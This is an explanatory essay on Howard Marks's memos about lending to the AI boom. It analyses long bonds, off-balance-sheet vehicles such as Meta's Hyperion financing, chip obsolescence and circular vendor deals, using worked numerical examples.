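# Howard Marks on debt financing, circular deals and data-center spending in the AI boom

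## Why Marks judges AI spending as a lender

Howard Marks co-founded Oaktree Capital Management, an investment firm that specializes in lending to companies and buying their existing debt. He is also known for his memos to Oaktree's clients, which he publishes on its website. Two of them, dated December 9, 2025 and November 11, 2026, discuss artificial intelligence and how much technology companies are spending on data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips that run AI systems. Companies paid for much of the early construction from their profits, but they began to borrow as the bills grew. Marks has been asking whether lenders should provide the money, and on what terms.

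Marks has been a lender for most of his career. In *What's Going on in Private Credit?*, Marks (2026) writes that debt rated below investment grade gained acceptance in the 1970s. Investment grade is the band for borrowers that rating agencies think unlikely to default. He moved from stocks to bonds in 1978. Bloomberg's *Brookfield to Acquire Remaining Oaktree Stake for $3 Billion* (2025) calls Oaktree a "distressed-debt specialist", meaning it buys the debt of companies in or near default, usually at a discount.

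In *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) calls himself "no techie" and claims to know no more about AI than most generalist investors. He counts two earlier warnings among his best, one in 2000 about technology and internet stocks and one in 2005–07 about how easily people were getting reckless deals done before the financial crisis. He had no expertise in the internet or subprime mortgage securities either, and says he simply described how the people around him were behaving. These examples give some support to judging a market by how people in it behave, but not much, because Marks chose them himself and doesn't say how many of his warnings came to nothing.

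Oaktree also has a commercial interest in how AI spending turns out. Marks disclosed in the December memo that the firm had made a few investments in data centers and that its parent, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure. The fund had $5 billion when it opened in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Brookfield launches $100 billion AI infrastructure program with Nvidia* (2025). Its backers included Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Brookfield aimed to buy up to $100 billion of assets by adding co-investors' money and borrowing, as Fierce Network's *PE firm Brookfield launches $100B AI Infrastructure Fund* explains. On August 3, 2026, Brookfield (2026) completed its purchase of the part of Oaktree it did not yet own, for which it had agreed to pay about $3 billion. Marks was to stay on Brookfield's board, Particle News reported.

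These interests conflict. Brookfield benefits if lenders keep financing data centers on easy terms, while a buyer of distressed debt benefits if other lenders are careless now and have to sell cheaply later. This doesn't refute Marks's arguments, but it does give him a stake in the outcome. He is vouching for his own side when he writes that Oaktree and Brookfield are both acting on what they think are prudent decisions.

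### What borrowing changes

A company can raise money by selling equity or by taking on debt. Equity is an ownership share whose value can rise without limit if the business succeeds, but it takes the first losses if the business fails. Debt is a promise to repay a fixed sum with interest. Lenders must be paid before owners, and in exchange they give up any share of the company's gains. Someone who lent to Nvidia in its early years got back only the loan and the interest, however much the shares rose.

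AI companies first relied mainly on equity capital, meaning cash from their existing businesses. The December memo cites the *Financial Times* on why that could not last. JPMorgan analysts had put the cost of the whole build-out at about $5 trillion, while the five biggest spenders (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), all hyperscalers, or very large cloud-computing companies, held about $350 billion between them at the end of September 2025. The comparison overstates the gap, because the cost is spread over years and most of these companies earn a great deal of new cash every quarter. Still, a fall in share buybacks, which companies tend to make when they have no better use for their cash, also suggests that the five have less to spare. 虎嗅网's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026) puts their combined buybacks at $48 billion in the last quarter of 2021 and $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

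Marks regards three effects of debt as certain. It magnifies losses as well as gains. It makes a venture more likely to fail in a difficult moment. And if the moment is bad enough, lenders lose money too, despite the layer of equity beneath them.

Leaving interest aside, suppose a data center costs $100 million, with $70 million from lenders and $30 million from owners. If the building's value falls by 20%, the owners' share drops from $30 million to $10 million, a loss of two-thirds, and the lenders are still covered. If it falls by 40%, the owners have nothing and the lenders are $10 million short. Debt also adds risk through its payment schedule. An owner with no debt can wait out two years of weak rents, but one who owes interest every quarter may default in the first year, even if the building would have recovered.

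Debt is not bad in itself, and Marks says he neither applauds nor fears its use in AI. He would judge a loan on four things: how much of the total funding is debt, how good the assets or cash flows behind it are, what other sources of cash the borrower could repay from, and whether the lender has an adequate margin of safety. That margin is how far the cash flow or asset value can fall before the lender loses money, and in the example it is 30%. Marks sets no thresholds for these criteria, so two careful lenders could agree on every fact about a loan and still disagree about whether to make it.

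### Uncertain outcomes and conjecture

Marks offers one rule that sounds firmer, which is that lenders may finance a venture whose outcome is uncertain, but not one whose outcome is "purely a matter of conjecture". He defines neither term, and he adds that people who understand the difference still have to apply it correctly.

Marks comes closest to defining when debt is appropriate by quoting at length Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson. Luria says debt suits investments with a predictable cash flow, an asset that can back the loan, or both, while equity is for people who want to own the growth but are unsure of the cash. Luria notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google already have the customers, pay from their own cash, and know that they are taking a risk. Luria contrasts them with a startup that borrows to build data centers for another startup, when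 both are losing large amounts of money and neither has the customers to show that the investment will pay off.

Those two are easy to tell apart, but most actual loans fall somewhere between them. A young company with no profits may borrow to put up a building that Microsoft has agreed to rent for fifteen years, which could be seen as a loan to a startup or, in substance, a loan to Microsoft. An AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) may be losing money while its sales multiply. The December memo mentions a report that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous two years, which proves that it has customers but is a poor basis for predicting year ten. Luria describes a range between healthy and unhealthy behavior. Marks also thinks in degrees, at least about stocks. Phillips (2026), in *Howard Marks*, reports that he places investments on a spectrum from analytical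 to speculative, with AI stocks nearer the speculative end.

Marks disclaims technical knowledge, and one of his younger advisers told him that AI might be able to do ten or a hundred times as much within a year or two, so nobody could say how many data centers the world would need. Taken literally, that means any loan that depends on future demand for computing fails the rule. Such a loan can still be acceptable if the payer's finances would hold up across most versions of the future. The rule is probably most usable when the lender applies it by finding out who pays if the forecast is wrong, which a credit analyst can often do without understanding the chips.

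Marks's own best-known investment seems at first to break the rule. In *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断，但没人能预测未来、不确定性仍是投资的本质*, 龙 recounts a July 2026 podcast interview in which Marks looked back at the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Oaktree had raised $11 billion for a distressed-debt fund, and it invested about $7 billion of that in fifteen weeks. Marks admitted that no historical data existed for the end of the financial system and that his team could only guess. They reasoned that if the system collapsed, it would hardly matter whether they had invested, but if it survived, they would have failed their clients by not investing.

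The two positions are compatible if price is taken into account. A buyer who pays 50 cents for a dollar of debt doubles their money if the borrower recovers, which is something like a shareholder's upside, while a lender who hands over the full dollar at a modest interest rate has no such upside. Marks complains about terms like these, noting that Meta and Alphabet had sold 30-year bonds that paid at most one percentage point more than US government debt. On this reading, he objects to guessing for a small, fixed reward, though he doesn't mention price when he states the rule.

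### O'Leary's case for equity

Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, explains the rule in a passage that Marks includes in the December memo. O'Leary argues that most new technologies turn into races in which one company takes all or most of the market. An investor who spreads equity across the field can count on the winner's gain to outweigh the losses on the rest. A lender who spreads loans across the same field collects only the agreed interest from the winner, which cannot make up for the losses on the other loans.

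If a shareholder puts $100 into each of ten companies, and one returns 20 times the stake while the other nine become worthless, the shareholder's $1,000 becomes $2,000. Suppose a lender instead makes each company a one-year loan of $100 at 8%, and recovers 40% of each loan to the nine that fail. The winner pays $108 and the losers pay $360 in total, so the lender ends up with $468. To break even, the lender would have had to charge the winner 540% interest.

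The result owes much to the number nine. With the same interest and the same recovery, the ten loans come out as follows.

| Borrowers that default | Total the lender gets back | Gain or loss on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,080 | +$80 |
| 1 | $1,012 | +$12 |
| 2 | $944 | −$56 |
| 5 | $740 | −$260 |
| 9 | $468 | −$532 |

Each sound loan earns $8 in interest and each default costs $60, so the interest just covers the losses at a default rate of 8/68, or about 12%. At that rate, the lender only gets the original money back. To earn more than the 4% available on government bonds, the lender needs defaults to stay below about 6%.

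So O'Leary's argument holds if losing the race means failing to repay, but many of the borrowers could lose and still repay. Alphabet could come fourth in AI and keep paying its bondholders from search advertising. The argument applies most strongly to AI labs and young data-center companies that have no other business, which are also the borrowers Luria worries about.

The equity side of the comparison also rests on an assumption about how much the winner returns. The shareholder needs ten times the stake from the winner to break even, and at anything under 4.7 times the loans would have done better. Elsewhere in the same memo, Marks is wary of such calculations. He observes that if Etched, a startup that had raised $120 million to build an AI chip, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, the expected return would be more than eight times the money. He calls this "lottery-ticket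 thinking", because a large enough imagined prize will justify almost any bet. O'Leary concedes that the pool may not include the winner, since Lycos led in search before Google, and MySpace in social media before Facebook. He says debt and equity would then both go to zero, but with a 40% recovery the lender would still have $400.

### How many things have to go right

By 2026 Marks thought more highly of AI. Fortune (2026) described him as awed by it that March, after he had approached the December memo with skepticism. In the July interview that 龙 reports, he also said that nothing in his experience, including the internet, had been so hard to predict. For a shareholder, AI's greater power may outweigh its unpredictability. A lender earns a fixed return, so it gains little if AI is more powerful than expected but bears the full risk if AI is less predictable.

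In *A Layman Thinks About AI*, his November 2026 memo, Marks calculates the odds for a top-down investor, who has to be right about the economy, the industry, the company and the market. If each judgment has a 60% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 13%. For AI, he names six things that an investor must get at least somewhat right: the evolution of the technology, demand for computing, the structure of competition, who benefits, the availability of financing, and timing. Marks doesn't calculate the combined probability for these six, but at 60% each it is under 5%. Assuming independence makes that figure too low, because strong demand would make financing easier to find, and judgments that tend to be right together have a better joint chance than the multiplication gives.

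According to the Chinese summary in 网易's *霍华德·马克斯：一个外行对AI的思考，谁能从AI投资中赚到钱？* (2026), Marks qualifies his argument later in the memo by noting that what an investor has to judge depends on the type of AI investment. A shareholder in a leading AI lab has to be right about all of technical progress, competition, pricing power, future profits and the share price. Someone who lends to a data center under a long contract has fewer things to judge: the tenant's credit, the contract terms, the power supply, and the residual value, or what the asset will still be worth when the lease or debt ends.

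A lender has to be right far more often than a shareholder, so having fewer judgments to make does not make the loan safe. If the 13% is applied to the earlier example, a shareholder with that chance of a twentyfold return can expect about $2.60 for every dollar. A lender with the same chance of full repayment, and a 40% recovery otherwise, can expect 49 cents. The lender needs an 88% success rate to break even, which with four independent judgments means being right about each of them 97% of the time. That overstates the danger somewhat, since a disappointing residual value need not cause a default if the rent has already paid down most of the loan. But while a lender could plausibly be 97% confident that Microsoft will pay its rent, nobody could claim that much confidence about which AI lab will lead in 2035.

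Large lenders such as the investment firms Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone make much the same case for themselves by stressing their tenants' multiyear contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters. The same article reports that the rating agency Moody's has warned about construction setbacks and about loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. Both warnings add to Marks's list of four. A tenant may owe nothing on an unfinished building, and local opposition can keep construction from starting. Coen's *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (2026) names such opposition among the obstacles to financing. A loan that matures before the lease ends has to be replaced, so even with a good tenant, the first lender depends on another being willing to lend on that day.

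## Long bonds, off-balance-sheet vehicles and short-lived chips

A company that borrows for 30 years can go a long time without refinancing, but its lenders bear the risk of whatever happens to the technology in those years. By December 2025, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet had sold 30-year bonds to pay for AI. Meta's and Alphabet's yielded at most 100 basis points (one percentage point) more than government bonds of the same length. Marks asked whether it was prudent to accept 30 years of technological uncertainty for a yield so close to that of riskless debt.

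### Testing the spread

The spread should at least cover the losses lenders expect from defaults. If lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults, a spread of 100 basis points covers a default rate of about 1.7% a year. A company with that default rate has a roughly 40% chance of defaulting at some point in 30 years. A spread of 50 basis points covers about a 22% chance of default over 30 years.

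Few people would put the chance of Alphabet defaulting by 2055 anywhere near 40%, so by this test the bonds pay well. Timing also helps the lenders, because new technology is more likely to ruin Alphabet in year 20 than in year two, and by then they would have collected two decades of extra interest. But a lender who only breaks even has earned nothing for taking the risk. Spreading money across such bonds also protects lenders less than usual, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt all three companies at once.

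Bondholders can also lose money without a default. If an investor pays face value for a 30-year bond with 5% interest and the yield on similar bonds then rises to 6%, the bond's price falls by about 14%. The 100-basis-point spread takes 14 years to pay that much. A rise of 0.07 percentage points lowers the price by about a year's spread. An insurer that holds the bond to maturity still receives every payment, so the danger is mainly to investors who may have to sell.

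The 14% figure supports Marks's complaint only if a wider spread causes the rise in yield. If government bond yields rise by a point, holders of government bonds lose about as much, and the loss has nothing to do with AI. But spreads can move that far. *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow* (Fu and Gaw, 2026) cites Barclays research that found spreads on AI data-center debt had widened by more than 100 basis points between June and August 2026, though that debt is generally riskier than Alphabet's bonds.

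Many investors have answered yes to Marks's question. *The AI Debt Wave* (Ablin, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold a 100-year sterling bond early in 2026 at a yield of 6.05%, and that investors ordered nearly ten times the amount on offer. In November, Meta borrowed €9 billion at rates from 4.3% to 6.4%, with the last bonds due in 2065. Orders reached €53 billion, according to *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026). Heavy demand is weak evidence that the bonds are fairly priced, since Marks argues that lenders in a boom accept too little return.

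A better defense of these bonds is that the borrowers can repay them from businesses other than AI, as Alphabet can from search advertising. At Meta, however, spending has caught up with the cash from those businesses. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) puts the company's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, at minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The rating agency S&P kept Meta's high rating but warned that it might lower it. Meta could restore its cash flow by building less, but long leases and guarantees commit it to some of the spending, and those commitments can be missing from its reported debt.

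### How a special-purpose vehicle works

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company that owns an asset and borrows against it. In a typical data-center deal, a technology company and an outside investor supply the equity, and the investor takes the majority stake. The technology company may manage the project, and it often signs a lease on the finished building. The SPV borrows most of the construction cost and repays its lenders from the rent.

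Marks simplifies when he says the technology company leaves the SPV's debt off its own balance sheet because it lacks majority ownership. For many SPVs, US accounting rules assign the debt to the "primary beneficiary", broadly the company that directs the SPV's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains. A company with a 20% stake could meet that test, so it has to assess its control of the SPV as well as its ownership share before leaving the debt out.

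If the technology company leaves when its lease allows, it stops owing rent, but the SPV still owes its remaining debt and has to find another tenant or sell the building. If the sale brings in too little to repay the lenders, they can't collect the shortfall from the technology company unless it has separately promised to pay.

Marks compares these arrangements with those of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and says SPVs were among the biggest contributors to its collapse. Enron used its vehicles to hide losses as well as debt. Its finance chief ran some of them, and the company had promised its own shares to cover their losses. The comparison is unfair when a sponsor announces its vehicle, describes the lease and has an auditor review the accounting. But an investor who looks only at the sponsor's reported debt can still be misled, because disclosure in a footnote doesn't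 change that figure.

### Meta's Hyperion financing

The largest example is Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl and kept 20%. A vehicle named Beignet then borrowed about $27 billion against a project worth about $30 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). Debt made up about 90% of the funding, compared with 25% on Meta's own balance sheet. Without help from Meta, the campus would be worth less than the debt if it lost more than a tenth of its value.

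Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five successive four-year leases, due to run from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049, but it can leave at each renewal. Lenders wanted two decades of rent and Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the campus goes up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum.

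According to Meta's announcement of the deal, the payment under this promise is capped and depends on certain conditions, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If the campus opens on time, the guarantee will last until about 2045, when the final renewal is due. If Meta renews then, it will owe rent until the bonds mature. The cap could matter more than the time limit. Suppose the agreed minimum is $20 billion, the lenders are still owed that amount, and the campus sells for $12 billion. Meta would owe the $8 billion difference if there were no cap, but a $6 billion cap would leave the lenders with a $2 billion loss.

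Marks writes that an SPV's debt is neither an obligation of the parent nor guaranteed by it. That is literally true of Hyperion, since Meta promised the venture a minimum value for the campus but did not promise to repay bondholders. But it misdescribes the risk, because Meta's promise was central to the loan. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the debt one notch below Meta's own. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that when S&P turned negative on Meta a year later, it did the same for Beignet.

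Two of Marks's concerns conflict here, because a broader guarantee makes the lenders safer but increases what Meta owes beyond its reported debt. Meta decided that it was not Beignet's primary beneficiary and left the vehicle off its balance sheet. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, identified that judgment as a key audit matter in the annual report. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee, even though one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. Calling this certain is a slight overstatement, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the minimum.

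Such a sale is least likely when lenders most need it, because Meta would probably leave when it needed less computing power, and other possible buyers might need less at the same time. The campus would then sell for a low price, and Meta would owe a large payment just when its own AI investments were doing badly. Enron's promises of its own shares had a similar flaw, as the shares lost value along with the assets they were supposed to protect. Meta is in a much stronger position because it has a large advertising business to pay from.

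Beignet's lenders were compensated for these risks with a yield of 6.58%, at least 100 basis points more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. If lenders lose 60% in a default, the extra interest covers an additional 1.7% chance of default each year. Meta pays this interest through higher rent, which will cost it more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta accepts this cost because shareholders value it like a software company, and keeping that valuation is worth far more than the extra interest.

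Schmedders calls the lenders' position thin because the project has only $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments, so its income could fall by about 11% before it missed a payment. A margin this small is less alarming when a single strong tenant owes a fixed rent than it would be for a hotel, where income changes every night, but the lenders then depend almost entirely on that tenant. By late October 2026, the bond manager Pimco, whose funds had bought about $18 billion of the debt, had sold roughly half of it at a profit before prices fell.

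Hyperion is one of many such commitments. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's count of about $970 billion in lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Webull's *Meta Platforms Has $420 Billion in Hidden Debt, and It’s Growing* reports a later *Nikkei Asia* estimate of $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet debt at Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The difference does not measure growth, because Moody's counted only leases and *Nikkei Asia* may have counted more. Future rent differs from ordinary debt because the tenant gets the use of a building in return, but the tenant must still pay it from the cash that bondholders are counting on.

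### When chips wear out before the debt

In the December memo, Marks asks whether chips and data centers will last long enough to repay the debt that paid for them. He gives no figure for the life of a chip, but an example shows why that lifespan matters. A vehicle spends $60 on chips that last five years and $40 on a building. It borrows $80 and repays it in equal parts over 15 years. If the chips lose value evenly and the building loses none, the lender's position changes as follows.

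| Years after the loan | Debt remaining | Value of chips and building | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $100 | +$20 |
| 3 | $64 | $64 | $0 |
| 5 | $53 | $40 | −$13 |
| 7.5 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| 10 | $27 | $40 | +$13 |

After five years, the vehicle owes $53 against a building worth at most $40. In this example, the assets are worth less than the debt from year three to year seven and a half, and the lender loses money only if the borrower stops paying during that period. If the chips last seven and a half years or longer, that period never occurs. Two lenders could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same loan if one is confident the chips will last five years and the other is confident they will last eight.

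Separate loans would solve much of the problem. If the vehicle borrowed $48 for the chips over five years and $32 for the building over 15, it would owe only $21 after five years. But it would have to repay $11.73 of principal in each of those years, compared with $5.33 under the single loan, and the chips would have to earn that money while they were still new.

The example is fairly close to the costs of a real campus. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt site for training AI costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of which ($5.6 billion) is computing equipment. The building may not hold its value either. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can draw 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling, so many older data centers are unsuitable. Another change of that size could make today's buildings obsolete. Marks quotes a JPMorgan analyst who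 says investors are asking whether they want to bear the residual value risk when data-center bonds mature, and he is glad they are asking.

Many building loans avoid the problem of short-lived chips because they don't pay for chips. In data centers, the tenant owns the computing equipment and the landlord provides the building and power, according to markusacademy's *Data Centers*. Hyperion seems to follow this pattern. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) lists the project's costs as buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, and doesn't mention chips.

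Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that other companies arranged about $35 billion of debt for chip systems and about $15.2 billion for data centers to provide Anthropic with computing capacity. Suppliers conditionally backed much of this debt. Financing the chips and data centers separately lets lenders choose which risk to take, though both kinds of loan depend on demand for AI.

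The mismatch is most direct in loans to specialist computing companies. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates that they have borrowed about $35 billion against AI chips and other assets. Schmedders notes that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has a loan that lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. During those two years, it would have to repay lenders by renting older chips to customers who have not yet signed.

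### What long leases protect against

Marks returned to data centers in his November 2026 memo. According to the Chinese summary in 网易, he examines the argument that they are a safe AI investment because every AI company needs them, whoever wins, and he identifies several risks. Some leases let the tenant leave under certain conditions. Regulators and local residents can block large sites, and power, cooling equipment and construction services may run short. Chips that serve as collateral may wear out before the borrower repays the debt. He expects the gap between good and bad data-center investments to be wider than for most infrastructure.

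Part of the reply, according to the same summary, is that the user usually bears the risk of chips becoming obsolete. The large asset managers add that their tenants can't easily leave. The EconoTimes article on long leases reports that Ares signs investment-grade hyperscalers to leases of 12 to 15 years, with no right to terminate and rent that rises with inflation. Blackstone's initial leases mostly last 15 to 20 years, and it describes 96% of its counterparties as investment grade. Blue Owl says its leases also generally run 15 to 20 years, but it is the majority owner of Hyperion, where Meta can leave every four years. The guarantee makes up for some of that difference, though how much depends on the contract.

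Even a lease with no exit clause may not produce rent on time. Moody's warns that a finished building may lack power or paying users, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure. Loans against computing contracts carry a similar risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, points out that CoreWeave's customers have to pay only if the company delivers the computing power. A lender who relies on Meta's credit also relies on CoreWeave to get the machines running.

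Bond investors are considering the credit of the company borrowing to build a data center as well as that of its tenant. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

When a hyperscaler buys its own chips, lenders to the data center's landlord avoid the direct risk that the chips lose value, but the hyperscaler's bondholders don't. If Meta uses a 30-year bond to buy chips that last five years, it will have to replace them five times before the bond matures, or repay the debt from something else. An insurer that lends against a Meta data center and also owns Meta's long bonds therefore has less protection from chip risk than the lease alone suggests.

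## Circular deals among chipmakers, AI labs and cloud providers

A long lease protects a lender only if the tenant can pay, and some AI companies get part of their cash from their own suppliers. In a circular deal, a supplier buys shares in a customer or lends it money, and the customer spends that money on the supplier's products. Such a loan is the simplest kind of vendor financing. Two companies can also achieve a similar effect by buying similar amounts from each other.

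According to the Chinese summary in 网易, Marks notes in his November 2026 memo that the money may pass through several companies before returning to the one that invested it. A chipmaker might invest in an AI lab, which rents computers from a cloud provider. The cloud provider then uses the rent to buy more chips from the chipmaker. Each transaction looks ordinary on its own, and the chipmaker's accounts show a sale to the cloud provider.

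### The telecom precedent

Marks compares the circular deals in AI to deals from the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid too much optical fiber. In the December 2025 memo, he writes that fiber owners bought capacity from each other so that both could report profits.

Suppose two fiber companies each sell the other $100 of capacity. Each books $100 of revenue immediately but treats the capacity it bought as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5 a year. Ignoring the cost of laying the fiber, both report a first-year profit of $95, although no net cash has moved. The remaining $95 of cost cancels that profit over the next 19 years.

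The companies can delay the losses by swapping again. If they make the same swap every year, each year's profit is $5 lower than the last and reaches zero in year 20. To report $95 again in the second year, they would have to swap about $105 of capacity. A swap can still make sense if each company needs a route that the other already has, because neither has to dig a new trench, but the immediate profit is misleading.

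Marks also recalls that equipment makers lent network operators the money to buy their equipment before the operators had enough customers. Today's AI deals resemble those loans more than the swaps, since Nvidia delivers chips that its customers use and needn't buy anything of equal value in return. Whether the profit lasts depends on what the customer earns with the chips. In the December memo, Marks also relays the investor Paul Kedrosky's warning that vendor financing will spread once lenders run out of good projects and start funding marginal ones.

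### The 2025 deals a year later

Marks took his main examples from *The New York Times*. Nvidia had announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would receive the money as it bought or leased Nvidia's chips. Goldman Sachs estimated that Nvidia would make 15% of its sales the following year through deals that critics call circular. Marks added that OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to other companies in the industry, though it had never turned a profit. He wondered whether the industry had invented a "perpetual motion machine".

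Nvidia then put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Even if all of it had gone to OpenAI, it would have covered little more than half of the announced $100 billion.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. If Goldman's 15% figure was right for that quarter, circular deals brought in about $17 billion. The other $98 billion would still be about 70% more than Nvidia's revenue a year earlier, so most of the growth would have come from other sales.

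But the 15% is a forecast, and the true share could be higher. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts Nvidia's data-center sales to hyperscalers at $60.1 billion. Sales to a group that includes specialist AI clouds and industrial companies were $47.5 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier. Nvidia supports some of those specialist clouds, so supplier money may matter most in the fastest-growing part of its business.

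OpenAI's commitments would come to $175 billion a year if it spread the $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years. Marks reports that the company responded to worries about these commitments by saying it would pay out of revenue from the same companies and had ways to back out. Relying on that revenue is itself circular unless those companies want OpenAI's products for their own sake. The ability to back out reduces the risk to OpenAI but increases it for anyone who has borrowed to build a data center for the company.

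### What the chipmaker risks

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $3 to make. The chipmaker books $7 of gross profit and holds a $10 stake in the lab. Because the $10 has come back as revenue, the chipmaker has spent only the $3 it took to make the chips. Whether it ultimately gains or loses depends on what the stake turns out to be worth.

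| What happens to the lab's shares | Profit on the chips | Gain or loss on the shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They become worthless | +$7 | −$10 | −$3 |
| They fall to $3 | +$7 | −$7 | $0 |
| They keep their value | +$7 | $0 | +$7 |
| They double | +$7 | +$10 | +$17 |

These proportions are close to Nvidia's. Its gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so chips it sells for $10 cost about $2.50 to make.

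If the lab finds enough paying customers, the chipmaker has made an ordinary, profitable investment. Otherwise, it has given away $3 of chips and reported a $7 profit that it later has to reverse. The two cases look identical on the day of the sale and can be distinguished only by revenue from outside the circle.

The chipmaker breaks even if the shares keep 30% of their value. An outside investor, who earns nothing on the chips, would lose $7 in that case. A supplier can therefore sensibly fund a lab that other investors would reject, so its investment is weak evidence that the lab is sound.

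This changes when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker could have earned the $7 without taking any risk on the lab. By taking shares instead, it gives up a $10 sale, so it needs the shares to be worth $10, as any other investor would. A supplier's investment is therefore better evidence about the lab during a shortage, and the supplier loses more if the investment fails.

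The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more than $3. Wallstreetcn reported in October 2026 that the five largest technology stocks traded at about 23 times their expected earnings. Investors who applied that multiple to the $7, ignoring taxes and overheads, would value it at $161, assuming the chipmaker will earn it every year. If the lab was a one-time customer, future earnings won't support most of that value.

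### Are the terms fair?

According to 网易's summary of the November memo, Marks asks whether circular deals are made at arm's length, on terms that unrelated companies would accept, and whether sellers are subsidizing buyers to keep market share. He also warns about how much the parties depend on one another.

A deal can fail the arm's-length test even if neither side loses money. Suppose the chips in the example would sell for $8 on the open market and the lab's shares are also worth $8. If the chipmaker pays $10 for the shares and the lab pays $10 for the chips, the two overpayments cancel out. But the chipmaker has reported $2 too much in sales, and the lab can tell other investors that its shares are worth 25% more than they are. An outsider can check for this by comparing the deal's prices with what other customers pay for the chips and what independent investors paid for the shares.

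Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks Nvidia is defending its market. In an interview recounted by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel says Nvidia under Jensen Huang has funded less certain AI labs and helped smaller cloud companies because Huang doesn't want the hyperscalers to dominate. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a chip that Nvidia sells to CoreWeave today could weaken those rivals in five years.

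Patel means this as praise, and it may be good strategy. But it implies that Nvidia would accept a poor return on a stake in exchange for a more competitive market, a benefit that a lender to the same company would not share.

Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading goes further, arguing that chipmakers have to subsidize purchases of their own products because the purchases wouldn't happen otherwise, according to Wallstreetcn. That seems inconsistent with the price of computing power in 2026. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that rents for AI chips had risen by 50–60%, as 龙 reports in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*. Baker cited a startup that expected an even larger increase, from about $2 an hour per chip to nearly $4 when it renewed seven months later.

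Baker invests in technology, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but other evidence supports his view. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈：OpenAI与Anthropic双雄争霸、谷歌掉队* that Anthropic was renting computing power from Elon Musk's xAI, a direct competitor, at three to four times the market price. With demand this strong, Nvidia could presumably have sold most of its chips without helping customers buy them. But the high rents are not conclusive, because some of the companies bidding them up are spending money that suppliers gave them.

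In *Commodification of Intelligence*, Gryc (2026) defends circular deals as normal finance for an industry in which computing power is becoming a commodity, like electricity or copper. His examples are Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Nvidia, which backs some of CoreWeave's debt and sells chips to CoreWeave.

The comparison is weaker when the lender is the seller, as when Nvidia finances CoreWeave. A copper smelter that lends to a mine and takes repayment in copper is a customer, so its willingness to pay early is evidence that it wants the metal. Nvidia's financing is evidence only that Nvidia wants to sell. Copper also has a public price, which makes an unfair contract easier to spot.

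An analyst in Osmonbekov's article calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slowdown would hurt both its sales and its investments. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, or more than three quarters' worth of revenue, and it would still have to meet them if customers ordered less.

Baker argues that free, downloadable AI models need just as much computing as the leading labs' models, so if they take business from the labs, profit will move to the companies that supply infrastructure. Nvidia would then lose money on its stakes in the labs but keep its chip sales. A lender to a data center leased by one of those labs would be worse off than Nvidia, because the tenant might fail even though demand for computing would continue.

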